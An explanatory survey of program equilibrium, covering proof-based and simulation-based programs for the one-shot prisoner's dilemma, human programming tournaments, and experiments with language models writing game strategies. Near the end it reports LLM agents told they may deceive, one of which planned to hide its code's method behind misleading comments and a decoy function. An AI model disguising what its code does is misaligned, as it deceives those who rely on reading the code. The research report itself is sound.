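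Specialists can get even an "easy" exercise wrong, which is a good reason to have a computer check the arguments. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof. The theory has about 11,000 theorems in 159,000 lines and took about two months to write. The researchers designed the definitions and the statements of the theorems, while AI agents wrote most of the code. Lean rejects invalid proofs, so readers don't have to trust the agents. Readers still have to trust that the definitions mean what they should, but there are only ten of these beyond an existing library of logic.

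About 96,000 of the lines go toward one ingredient of the bounded theorem. In step 2 of Löb's argument, a record of checking a proof serves as a new proof, so the record must not be too long. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the record is at most a fixed multiple of the original proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16. The weaker bound is enough because the argument checks only proofs that are very short compared with k.

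However, the weaker bound gives little information about practical budgets, because even (log₂ k)^16 is larger than k until k has 33 digits. The real threshold may be far lower, but this proof doesn't show that it is.

### Proving that a search failed

Duclaux and colleagues examined 78 pairings among twelve programs and determined the outcome of 69. In the other nine, the outcome depends on whether one program can prove, within its budget, that some search has failed.

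A proof of what a program does can be longer than any proof the program itself searches for. For example, a program might search all proofs of at most k characters for one showing that it defects against a copy of itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proved statement would be false. A sound system proves no false statements, so the search fails and the program defects. The statement "this program defects against its copy" is therefore true but has no proof of k characters or fewer. It does have a longer proof, which lists every candidate of at most k characters and shows that none of them works.

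How much longer the proof has to be is an open question in logic. It is closely related to how many characters a system needs to prove that it contains no contradiction of length n. Friedman and Pudlák showed that this number grows at least as fast as some power of n, but nobody knows whether about n characters are enough. Duclaux and colleagues show that if the searches succeed in the unsettled pairings, such as CUPOD against CIMCIC, about n characters are enough.

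PrudentBot is also affected, because it has to prove that its opponent defects against a defector. For an opponent like DUPOC, this means proving that a proof search fails. Barasz and colleagues expected that "with the right parameters" all their theorems would hold for programs with proof budgets. But if PrudentBot uses the same budget for both proofs, whether it cooperates with itself or with DUPOC depends on the open question. A larger budget for the second proof might restore cooperation. DUPOC avoids the problem when it plays a copy of itself, because it only has to prove that a search succeeds.

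The gaps have only a small effect on how well DUPOC does in a mixed population. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, in which those with above-average payoffs became more common. When they assumed that the proofs needed in unsettled pairings are too long to find, all 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation, with DUPOC present in every one. When they assumed that the proofs can be found, 95.9 percent did. They then returned to the first assumption and added two programs, one that cooperates with everyone except DUPOC and one that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD. In that case, 97.5 percent reached full cooperation. The program that singles out DUPOC can give unconditional defectors an advantage over it, because it cooperates with them but not with DUPOC.

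### The cost of looking for proofs

Critch and colleagues define programs that search for proofs by trying every string of characters in alphabetical order. With 100 possible characters, there are 10^100 strings of length 50, and useful proofs are much longer. Duclaux and colleagues call this search computationally impractical and determine outcomes by proving theorems about the programs instead of running them.

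Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If both programs start with the known proof that they cooperate, they finish in a fraction of a second. The researchers conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two such programs with existing software for formal proofs, but leave building them as an open problem.

This works well against opponents whose programmers have prepared a proof in advance. It doesn't help against others, because DUPOC may have to try every candidate proof before it defects. A practical version would need a time limit. The limit wouldn't make the program exploitable, since it would still cooperate only after finding a valid proof. But its opponent would have to prove that the search succeeds within the limit, which depends on the order in which the program tries candidates. The programmers would therefore need to agree on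 some conventions, such as where to look for a proof first. Critch and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between speed and the freedom to write programs differently. Such conventions are still much less restrictive than requiring identical text, as copy-check programs do.

Another difficulty is that many programs have no manageable proof of what they will do. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* makes this objection and favors simulating the opponent as a more intuitive approach. DUPOC defects against any program it can't analyse, even one that would have cooperated. Critch and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it rewards programmers for writing code that others can verify. That incentive works only if programmers can write such code. Duclaux and colleagues note a large gap between these toy programs and neural networks. They also study programs with only partial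 information about each other.

Barasz and colleagues were cautious about applications because their model assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly intractable computations, both of which they considered artificial. They described their theorems as "only a demonstration that it is possible" to cooperate in this way. A programmer could reduce the computation by publishing a proof along with the program, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The opponent would then need only a proof checker, but someone would still have to write the proof.

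## Programs that simulate each other

Running the opponent's program is usually much easier than proving something about it, as DUPOC has to do. The obvious strategy is to run the opponent's program with one's own code as input and copy the result. A program that does this cooperates with one that always cooperates and defects against one that always defects.

The program works well if only one player uses it. If player 2 knows that player 1 has submitted it, player 2 earns more by always cooperating, which gives 3, than by always defecting, which gives 1.

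If both programs simulate their opponent, each simulation starts another and neither program outputs a move. Duclaux and colleagues describe simulation and proof as closely related, because a completed simulation is a proof of what a program does, but they concentrated on proofs because of this regress. DUPOC avoids the regress because one general argument can cover every level of it at once, while a simulation has to go through the levels one by one.

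### Cooperating at random

*Robust program equilibrium* fixes the copying program by adding one instruction. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program on its own code and copies the resulting action. This program is called ε-grounded FairBot, shortened here to grounded FairBot.

Suppose both players use it with ε = 0.1. Player 1's program has a 10 percent chance of stopping at once. Otherwise it runs player 2's program, which has the same chance of stopping, and so on. The probability that the chain is still going after n runs is 0.9^n, which is about 0.5 percent for 50 runs and 1 in 38,000 for 100. This probability shrinks toward zero, so the chain ends with probability 1. The average number of runs, including the original one, is 1/ε, or ten.

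The last program in the chain cooperates because of its random draw. The program that ran it copies this action, and so does every program further up. Two grounded FairBots therefore cooperate every time, even though each cooperates unconditionally only 10 percent of the time.

The players' programs don't need to have the same text, because spacing and variable names don't affect what a program does. They don't need the same ε either. One player can use the original copying program, with ε = 0, since the other player's random draws are enough to end the chain of simulations.

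### How large ε can be

A program that always defects exploits grounded FairBot whenever FairBot's random draw makes it cooperate. The defector earns 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4ε. With ε = 0.1, the defector averages 1.4, far less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. Grounded FairBot averages 1 − ε, or 0.9, slightly below the threat point.

Always defecting pays only if ε is above 1/2, but a player could also defect occasionally. Suppose a program defects against grounded FairBot with probability q. Grounded FairBot simulates it with probability 1 − ε and copies what it sees, so it defects with probability (1 − ε)q. The deviating program can't behave well in the simulation and badly in the real game, because it receives the same input in both. The two runs use separate random draws, so the players' actions are independent and the deviator expects

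3 + [2 − 3(1 − ε)]q − (1 − ε)q².

Defecting with probability q gains the deviator 2q points against a cooperator, but loses 3(1 − ε)q points because it makes grounded FairBot defect more often. The squared term is negligible when q is small, so the deviator profits if 2 is greater than 3(1 − ε), that is, if ε is above 1/3. If ε is at most 1/3, no value of q helps. Two grounded FairBots are therefore an equilibrium exactly when neither uses an ε above 1/3. With ε = 0.4, for example, always defecting earns 2.6, but defecting one time in six earns about 3.02.

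Oesterheld gives the limit as 2/3, for a prisoner's dilemma in which defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5. The results agree, because with a payoff of 4, defecting gains only 1, which is at most 3(1 − ε) when ε is at most 2/3. The squared term also disappears, so occasional and constant defection become profitable at the same value of ε.

A smaller ε leaves less to exploit but makes the program slower.

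| ε | Average runs against a copy | Payoff of a program that always defects | Grounded FairBot's payoff against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.004 | 0.999 |

The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists long running times among the method's weaknesses. In episode 49 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, Oesterheld agrees that a very small ε wastes effort, since the programs call each other many times without producing new information. He suggests that a compiler could recognise the pattern and skip the calls. It could draw the length of the chain directly, or determine that the result is cooperation whatever the length. This would save time only against programs that the compiler can recognise.

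### Tit for tat in a single round

Grounded FairBot in effect plays tit for tat in simulation. The innermost run corresponds to the first round, where the program cooperates with no earlier move to copy, and each run further out copies the opponent's previous move. Only the action in the last round, which is the outermost run, counts.

The payoffs correspond too. If a repeated game ends with probability ε after each round, it lasts 1/ε rounds on average. A player who always defects against tit for tat earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + (1/ε − 1). Dividing this by the average number of rounds gives 1 + 4ε, which is also the expected payoff in the single-round game.

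*Robust program equilibrium* uses this correspondence to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs, as long as the strategy responds only to the opponent's last move. The programs inherit properties of the strategies, such as how much an opponent can exploit them. The construction doesn't work for grim, which has to remember every earlier round. It also doesn't work for "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected. A program for that strategy would have to simulate both players' last moves.

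Like tit for tat, grounded FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it earns 3 when it could have earned 5. Barasz and colleagues considered this a flaw in DUPOC. Oesterheld is less sure, because a player may submit a program that always cooperates as part of a larger strategy. Suppose a player chooses at random from an infinite list of programs. Program 1 always cooperates, and each later program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with the program before it. The player submits program 1 with probability 10 percent, and each later program is 90 percent as likely as the one before, so program 2 has probability 9 percent. An opponent that defects only against program 1 gains 2 points 10 percent of the time but loses 3 points 9 percent of the time, so it does worse than if it cooperated with every program on the list.

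Daniel Filan, the AXRP interviewer, objects that some people do submit naive programs, and that a good program should exploit them. This seems right for an open tournament and less so for a game against an expert. Exploiting naive programs is also hard to do by simulation, because the program must determine whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. It could run the opponent against a program that defects, but the opponent would then be reading different code and might respond differently than it would to the original.

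### Why a third player causes trouble

With three players, the natural extension is to simulate both opponents and cooperate only if both do. However, each run then starts two more with probability 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 more on average, so ten levels down there are about 357 runs on average. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that for any ε below 1/2, the probability that the process ever stops is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is one in nine for ε = 0.1. An ε above 1/2 would make the process stop, but the programs would then cooperate without simulating anyone more than half the time.

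Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids the explosion, and in some games it is enough. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each cooperator adds 1 point to everyone's payoff and each defector keeps 2 points instead. If one player defects with a small probability q, each of the others ends up defecting with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), either because it simulated the defector or because it simulated the other player, which had simulated the defector. With ε = 0.1, the defector gains q on average from its own defection and loses about 1.64q from the others'. The three programs are an equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3.

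This works because defecting punishes everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 are tempted to defect, and player 1 can punish one of them only by taking 3 points from that player and giving them to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, player 2 may be the culprit or may be punishing player 3. Punishing the wrong player would reward the defector. Cooper and colleagues show that if each program can run only one simulation, no choice of whom to simulate, and how often, solves this problem.

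### Stopping at the same moment

The simulations multiply because each one draws its own random numbers, so they stop at different times. Cooper and colleagues make them stop together. Their main construction gives every program the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs every player's program, including its own, on copies of the list with numbers removed from the front.

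Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04.

| List the program receives | Numbers before the first below 0.1 | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04, … | 0 | acts without simulating anyone |
| 0.35, 0.04, … | 1 | runs all the programs on the list from 0.04 |
| 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, … | 2 | runs all the programs on the lists from 0.04 and from 0.35 |

Every simulation receives a shorter list than the program that started it, so the process must end when it reaches 0.04. The program in the last row receives everyone's actions from two earlier "rounds" before it acts in the third. It can therefore identify the first player to defect and use grim or any other computable strategy for a repeated game.

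Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs. For any number of players, the programs can achieve every feasible set of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than their threat point, provided ε is small enough. Unlike Tennenholtz's theorem, theirs covers payoffs that require correlated actions.

The number of runs still grows quickly if the programs repeat the same work. With three players and 20 earlier rounds, running each call separately takes 4^20 runs, or about a trillion, and with ε = 0.1 the programs have to look back at least that far 12 percent of the time. Without storage, the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs halt with probability 1. But most of these runs are duplicates. Only three programs run in each of the 20 rounds, so a program that stores results needs only 60 simulations. The expected running time is then at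 most polynomial in 1/ε, as long as the strategy is fast to compute.

The players have to agree on more than they do with grounded FairBot, because they need the same source of random numbers and the same ε. If their values of ε differ slightly, the programs still halt, but they no longer correspond to a repeated game, so the theorem doesn't apply. The programs also have to be ready to punish anyone who uses private random numbers, since a simulation can't predict the outcome of another player's private draw.

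If nobody supplies a shared list, the players can create one. Each puts a random seed into its program, and the programs combine the seeds to generate the list, much as Fortnow's programs combine their random bits. A finite seed can produce only finitely many lists, however, so there is a longest possible wait before a number below ε. A program that received the list with the longest wait could deduce that it was not in a simulation and defect safely. This brings back the problem of the known last round. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long seeds such lists would take too much computation to find and be too rare to matter, but they leave this for future work.

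### When each program has its own random numbers

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program can feed its own to the programs it simulates. Its simulations still stop together, but their results may differ from those of the other players' simulations and from what the other players actually do.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If some defect, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer, and if two pirates do, everyone gets 9. The other two pirates can therefore hold a defector to 9, but only if both hire lawyers.

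Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that is the same in every simulation a given opponent runs. Each opponent sees the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other opponent and of what pirate 1 actually does. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so only 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 is still first in line for the 14 pieces and averages about 10.66. Both figures are above 10, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs. With shared random numbers, both opponents see the same thing, and the threat works.

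A cleverer simulation can't solve this. Cooper and colleagues consider every program that uses the others' code only by running it, either on the players' programs or on other programs that obey the same restriction. They assume that no program punishes an opponent by running forever. Each program then has a depth, the number of levels of simulation it runs, and another program can observe its behavior at a given depth only by going at least one level deeper.

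In the pirate game, let d be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches at least 75 percent of the time, and suppose pirate 1 defects whenever it gets that far. To deter this, pirate 2 has to reach depth d + 1 at least 75 percent of the time. But then pirate 2 could defect at that depth. To deter that, pirate 1 would have to reach depth d + 2 at least 75 percent of the time, which contradicts the choice of d. The pirates therefore can't sustain full cooperation by simulation alone, although they can with Tennenholtz's copy-checking programs.

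Cooperation is still possible in many games. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do. In these games, the players can achieve any payoffs above their threat points that they could produce by randomising independently. The theorem covers the prisoner's dilemma if defecting against a cooperator gives a player 4 points, because cooperating then always adds 3 points to the other player's payoff and defecting always adds 1 to one's own. If it gives 5 points, the theorem doesn't apply, but two grounded FairBots with a small enough ε still cooperate.

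In some games it helps if only one player simulates the other. Cooper and colleagues describe one in which player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles the money to $6, and player 2 can keep it all or return $4. Player 2's program ignores its input and returns $4. Player 1's program simulates player 2's program twice, with separate random numbers, and sends the money only if both simulations return $4.

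A single simulation would not be enough. If player 2 kept everything with probability q, it would receive the money with probability 1 − q and keep an average of 2 + 4q dollars each time it received it. With q = 1/4, player 2 would average $2.25, more than the $2 it gets by being fair. With two simulations, player 1 sends the money with probability (1 − q)², and no value of q earns player 2 more than $2 on average. Repeated sampling is safe here because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which payoffs simulation can achieve in general without shared randomness.

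### Do different designs cooperate?

A method for robust cooperation should also work when the other player uses a different one. Oesterheld tested this by pairing grounded FairBot with copy-checking and proof-based programs in the prisoner's dilemma.

Grounded FairBot and DUPOC cooperate with each other. If DUPOC cooperates, grounded FairBot does too, either because it copies DUPOC or because of its random draw. A proof that grounded FairBot cooperates would make DUPOC cooperate, and grounded FairBot would then cooperate as the proof says. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Grounded FairBot runs DUPOC at most once, because DUPOC doesn't simulate other programs. That run includes DUPOC's whole proof search, so a slow search makes both programs slow.

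CIMCIC searches for a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Against grounded FairBot, this proof doesn't require Löb's theorem, because the implication follows directly from grounded FairBot's code. Oesterheld remarks that playing against grounded FairBot is like playing against a copy of oneself, which explains why programs designed to cooperate with their copies also cooperate with it.

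PrudentBot has to be adjusted to cooperate with grounded FairBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that provably defect against a program that always defects, and grounded FairBot cooperates with that program with probability ε. Oesterheld's version requires only that the opponent defect against that program with probability at least θ, so it cooperates with grounded FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is 0.95 and ε is 0.1, PrudentBot defects and gets 1.4, while grounded FairBot gets 0.9. Lowering ε to 0.05 restores cooperation. PrudentBot's programmer therefore has to choose a θ that allows for the ε others are likely to use.

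With these values set suitably, any two of the four programs cooperate, and each pair is an equilibrium. With the usual payoffs, this requires ε to be at most 1/3. The proofs ignore limits on proof length, which matter particularly for PrudentBot. Copy-checking programs don't cooperate with any of the four.

The result is encouraging because programmers who have never been in contact don't have to agree on a method. But it covers one symmetric game in which the good outcome is obvious. In a game with several ways to cooperate, two programmers who both want to cooperate could still write programs that aim for different outcomes.

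### Copying, proving and simulating compared

The table compares one program of each kind in the prisoner's dilemma. Its last row gives the payoffs that each kind can achieve in finite games generally.

| | Copy-checking | DUPOC | Grounded FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with | programs with identical text | programs that it can prove will cooperate | programs that cooperate when it runs them, and others with probability ε |
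| Work against a copy | one comparison of texts | one proof search | 1/ε runs on average |
| Payoff against constant defection | 1 | 1 | 1 − ε |
| Payoff against constant cooperation | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Payoffs achievable by programs of this kind | any at or above the threat points that independent randomising can produce | no general theorem yet | with shared randomness, any feasible payoffs above the threat points; otherwise fewer |

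Copy-checking takes the least computation and is the easiest to generalise, but it depends on the players agreeing on an exact text. Proof and simulation both tolerate harmless rewrites. Simulation also works on programs that nobody can analyse, such as large neural networks, if the player can run them, which is probably its greatest practical advantage over proof. Proof can be better against an opponent that is easy to analyse, because it gives certainty and the computation it needs doesn't grow as ε shrinks. In these models simulation takes time but costs no money, whereas in other models players pay for each simulation.

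"Robust" has no agreed formal definition here. By the ordinary definition of equilibrium, two copy-checking programs qualify just as two grounded FairBots do. Oesterheld recalls that when he and his co-authors presented their results at a conference, a game theorist found it strange that they had not built robustness into a new definition of equilibrium. Such a definition would have to specify which changes to a program count as harmless and how severely to punish a player who defects 5 percent of the time. The answers may differ from game to game.

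Oesterheld expects that proof-based programs with access to shared randomness could also achieve the full range of payoffs in the folk theorem, perhaps combined with some simulation, but nobody has proved it. He has mixed feelings about such theorems because they allow bad outcomes as well as good ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs that use a shared list can sustain payoffs of 1.01 each as well as 3 each, so their users must agree on which to aim for. Two grounded FairBots always cooperate, so their users only have to agree to keep ε small.

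## What people and language models write when they play these games

A player in an open contest doesn't know whether anyone else will submit a program like grounded FairBot. Some entrants will submit much simpler programs or ones that don't work. LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, held two such contests, in 2013 and 2014. More recently, researchers have given similar tasks to language models.

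### The 2013 tournament: one round, in Scheme

Entrants in a 2013 contest wrote programs to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. Each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move. Programs could be any length. The payoffs were 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. A program that crashed or ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, but its opponent was scored as if the program had defected.

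In the tournament reported in AlexMennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), each of the 21 entries played every other entry once. The top three entries, which scored 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored the opponent's code and chose at random.

If every program had always cooperated, each would have scored 40 points, one more than the winner got. The average score was 29.4. With these payoffs, each cooperative move adds a point to the two players' combined score, and each failure to answer subtracts one. The scores therefore imply that the programs cooperated in at least 197 of their 420 moves, or 47 percent.

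The order at the top depended a lot on luck. When a forum member ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores, the ranking changed.

| Program | Original score | Average over 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with unconditional cooperators; otherwise waits nine seconds and defects | 33 | 37.1 |
| Copies the simulated opponent, but only if the opponent passes a test of how it reproduces its own code | 34 | 36.2 |
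| Defects at random 80 percent of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| Copies the simulated opponent, with a check for altered code | 34 | 34.4 |
| Tosses a fair coin (two entries) | 38 and 36 | 32.0 and 32.5 |
| Always cooperates (three entries) | 24, 28 and 26 | 26.1 each |

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, cites the tournament as a case where analysing the opponent failed so badly that the top three programs didn't do it. The repeated runs weaken this example, since four of the top five programs examined their opponents in some way. But the two best programs hardly ever cooperated. In the original run, one cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators and the other defected against everyone.

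Defection did well because few opponents made their moves depend on whether the other program would defect. With these payoffs, defecting adds 1 point to a player's score whatever the opponent does, and the opponent's cooperation adds 2. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance that the opponent cooperates by at least 50 percentage points. The program that defected against everyone scored 34, so seven of its 20 opponents must have cooperated with it.

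Several entrants tried to write conditional cooperators. Before the deadline, one of them posted a program that was in effect grounded FairBot, five years before Oesterheld's paper. Variants of it took second and fourth place in the repeated runs, but the entrant who came second had expected their program to meet many more of these variants and to cooperate more often.

There was some reason to submit a program that always cooperates. One person who did so had simulated the strategies discussed on the forum and found that always cooperating ranked well. Many of those strategies, like the sample program in the rules, tested whether the opponent would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. Such tests also protected the unconditional cooperators in the tournament itself. These entries averaged 26.1 points, at 2 points for each opponent that cooperated, so about 13 of their 20 opponents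 cooperated with them, although defecting would have earned those opponents more. One entrant had removed a check like PrudentBot's, which would have exploited unconditional cooperators, for fear of failing other programs' tests. Barasz and colleagues disagree with Oesterheld about whether to exploit unconditional cooperators, and this question affected the programs people wrote.

Some programs failed. One crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code, because its author had misunderstood how Scheme would execute the simulation. Another ran out of time against the program that waits nine seconds. The wait was meant to make an opponent that simulated the program twice use up its ten seconds and score 0 instead of 1. The wait earned the program no extra points, but lowering a rival's score helps in a contest where only rank matters. The program in last place, with 20 points,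 cooperated with constant defectors and defected against itself. Its author noticed this before submitting it but didn't bother to fix it.

### The 2014 tournament: a hundred rounds, in Haskell

The 2014 contest used the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each match lasted exactly 100 rounds. Entrants wrote their programs in Haskell, and each program had five seconds per move. A program couldn't read its opponent's code, but it could run the opponent on any history and get the resulting move. After all the programs played each other, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the rest played again until one program remained or the survivors tied. The organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times.

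Eight of the eleven entries used simulation. Three of these, CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot, tied for first place in 963 of the 1,000 tournaments. All three used simulation mainly to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection, cooperating if it would and defecting if not. Four programs never got past the first stage, including one that always defected. Another of the four, Pip, had nearly 500 dense lines of code for sorting opponents into types, but it defected against copies of itself.

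Most of the winners' success probably came from ordinary reciprocity. A variant of tit for tat that never simulated its opponents had the second-highest average score in the first stage, and DavidMonRoBot's author thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well as his program.

Simulation mattered more near the end of a match, where backward induction starts. One entrant described a program that blocks the induction and defects forever after any defection. In round 98, it also simulates the opponent's moves in rounds 99 and 100, assuming that both players cooperate until then, and defects if the simulation shows a defection. An opponent that would defect in the last round therefore earns at most 3 points in the last three rounds instead of 9. Two copies of the program cooperate for all 100 rounds, and they avoid infinite regress because neither runs a simulation after round 98. A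 program that only reads the history can't do this, because it can punish a defection only after it has happened.

Some of the entries defected near the end. A program called TatForTit won 32 of the tournaments this way. Against CheeseBot, it defected in round 98 and won 298 to 293, although both would have scored 300 if they had cooperated throughout. Giving up 2 points to lower a rival's score by 7 makes sense in an elimination contest, but not in the game the theory describes. In two of the 1,000 tournaments, a single defection, probably caused by an irregularity in processing time, started a long run of mutual defection and changed which programs advanced.

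Cooperation was much more common than in the 2013 contest. Repeated play, a ready-made command for simulation and the fame of tit for tat probably all helped, but the two contests differed in too many ways to tell how much each mattered.

### Can language models predict what a program will do?

The human entrants of 2013 found it hard to analyse other people's code automatically. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models could analyse code by reading it. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public Python library and asked twelve models whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In one version of the test, they removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models reasoned before answering.

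| Model | Original code | Renamed code |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 84.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 83.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 83.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B) | 83.0 | 75.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 82.2 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 80.1 | 72.2 |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 79.7 | 73.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1 | 65.6 |

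Reasoning made a large difference to the weaker models. Mistral Small got only 40.2 percent right on the original code when it had to answer without reasoning first, which is worse than tossing a coin. Programs that randomise were harder for all the models to predict.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so their scores are best treated as a minimum for what models can do. But the question was easier than the one a player faces. A player needs to know how the opponent will respond to the player's own program, which, unlike an unconditional cooperator, may choose its move based on the opponent. Even the best model was wrong about one program in eight, so a player who relied on it would lack DUPOC's guarantee against exploitation.

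### Programs that language models write

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had pairs of agents, all based on Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. Each run had ten stages, and in each stage the programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Before writing a new program, an agent saw the opponent's previous one and the results so far. It then planned its strategy in prose and translated the plan into Python. The programs could read each other's current code while they ran.

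All the agents had instructions to maximise their score. "Cooperative" agents were to do so as cooperatively as possible and without deception, while "deceptive" agents could mislead the opponent through the logic or presentation of their code. A third type had no further instructions about honesty or cooperation.

All three types of agent generally earned the most against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited the cooperative agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents.

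In the first stage, programs made heavy use of the opponent's code. The agents soon switched to simple variants of tit for tat that looked only at past moves. The agents still adapted to each other between stages. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified only 9.9 percent of later strategies as developed independently of the opponent's previous program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe these simple strategies as nearly optimal. That is fair for a ten-round match, since a player can gain only 2 points against tit for tat, by defecting in the last round. Two tit-for-tat programs therefore nearly form a program equilibrium. A program could remove this gain by checking the opponent's code for a last-round defection, an ability the agents stopped using.

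The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player gains 1 point for collecting any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is the opponent's colour. Programs for this game became more complex over the stages instead of simpler, presumably because no strategy as simple and well known as tit for tat was available.

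One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned a program that would try every move, simulate the opponent's reply and choose the move with the best result. The agent planned to disguise this method with misleading comments and a decoy function that looked like a simple greedy rule. The finished program did look one move ahead, but it contained neither the decoy nor the misleading comments. GPT-4o labelled strategies as feints almost only when they came from deceptive agents. But it had read their private plans as well as their code, so some of the labels may reflect intentions that the agents never put into their programs.

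Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated which type of agent would spread in a population where types with above-average payoffs become more common. In the Coin Game, the agents with no instruction about deception or cooperation took over from every starting point. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. They call such outcomes approximate program equilibria. The term seems too strong, because the calculation considers only two alternatives to each type, and a program equilibrium has to withstand every program a player could submit.

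In a separate experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, not only identical ones. It wrote the two programs in each pair in separate sessions, with no coordination. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation a program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. These results don't establish that checking for similarity fixes the brittleness of copy-check programs, because the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat if the comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that did only this would cooperate without comparing anything. A better test would be a one-shot game, where tit for tat has no past moves to copy.

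### Strategies in prose, with a model as referee

Glass argues that if players are going to have a language model interpret the opponent's code, they may as well submit a description of their strategy. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, a dictator has an endowment of 60 and either shares it equally with a recipient or takes all of it. The dictator's strategy is a short text that can refer to the recipient's text. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both and decides what the dictator's strategy requires.

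Nine strategies played each other and themselves in both roles. A player who receives v gets a payoff of ln(1 + v), so sharing lowers the dictator's payoff by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43. The two rounds between a pair together form a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7.55, 6.87, 4.11 and 3.43.

| Strategy | Shares with | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | recipients that would share with it | 59.06 |
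| Cooperation coalition | cooperative recipients, except those that are too generous to defectors | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | recipients that would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.65 |
| Conditional cooperator | recipients with norms of reciprocity | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | recipients that seem cooperative or kind | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | recipients whose copies would share with each other | 55.62 |
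| Intelligence | recipients whose decisions depend on the other player | 52.86 |
| Generous | everyone | 48.08 |
| Selfish | no one | 40.43 |

Conditional strategies clearly did best, and universal sharing would have given each player 61.8, only slightly more than Mirror got. But players in this game gain unusually little by exploiting a cooperator. Doing so instead of cooperating in return gains a player a quarter of what mutual cooperation gains over mutual defection, whereas with the usual payoffs the two gains are equal. If payoffs were proportional to the amount received, sharing would create no joint gain. Everyone choosing Selfish is still an equilibrium among these nine strategies, just as mutual defection remains one between code-reading programs.

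When Mirror meets Mirror, the texts allow both players to share or both to take, as with van der Hoek and colleagues' matching conditions. The referee resolves this by assuming that whoever wrote a reciprocal strategy intends to cooperate, so the cooperation between these strategies depends partly on the referee's interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 79 of the 81 original decisions and Claude Fable 5 matched 78, so at least these models tend to interpret the texts the same way. In eight rounds that involved Chivalry, Fable's security filter wrongly flagged the harmless text as a threat, and another model decided instead.

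Two strategies meant to support cooperation can still fail to cooperate with each other. Chivalry protects unconditional sharers, while Cooperation coalition punishes those sharers for subsidising defectors, so each strategy takes from the other. They differ only in how they treat a third player, but that difference makes each lose 2.76 points when they meet.

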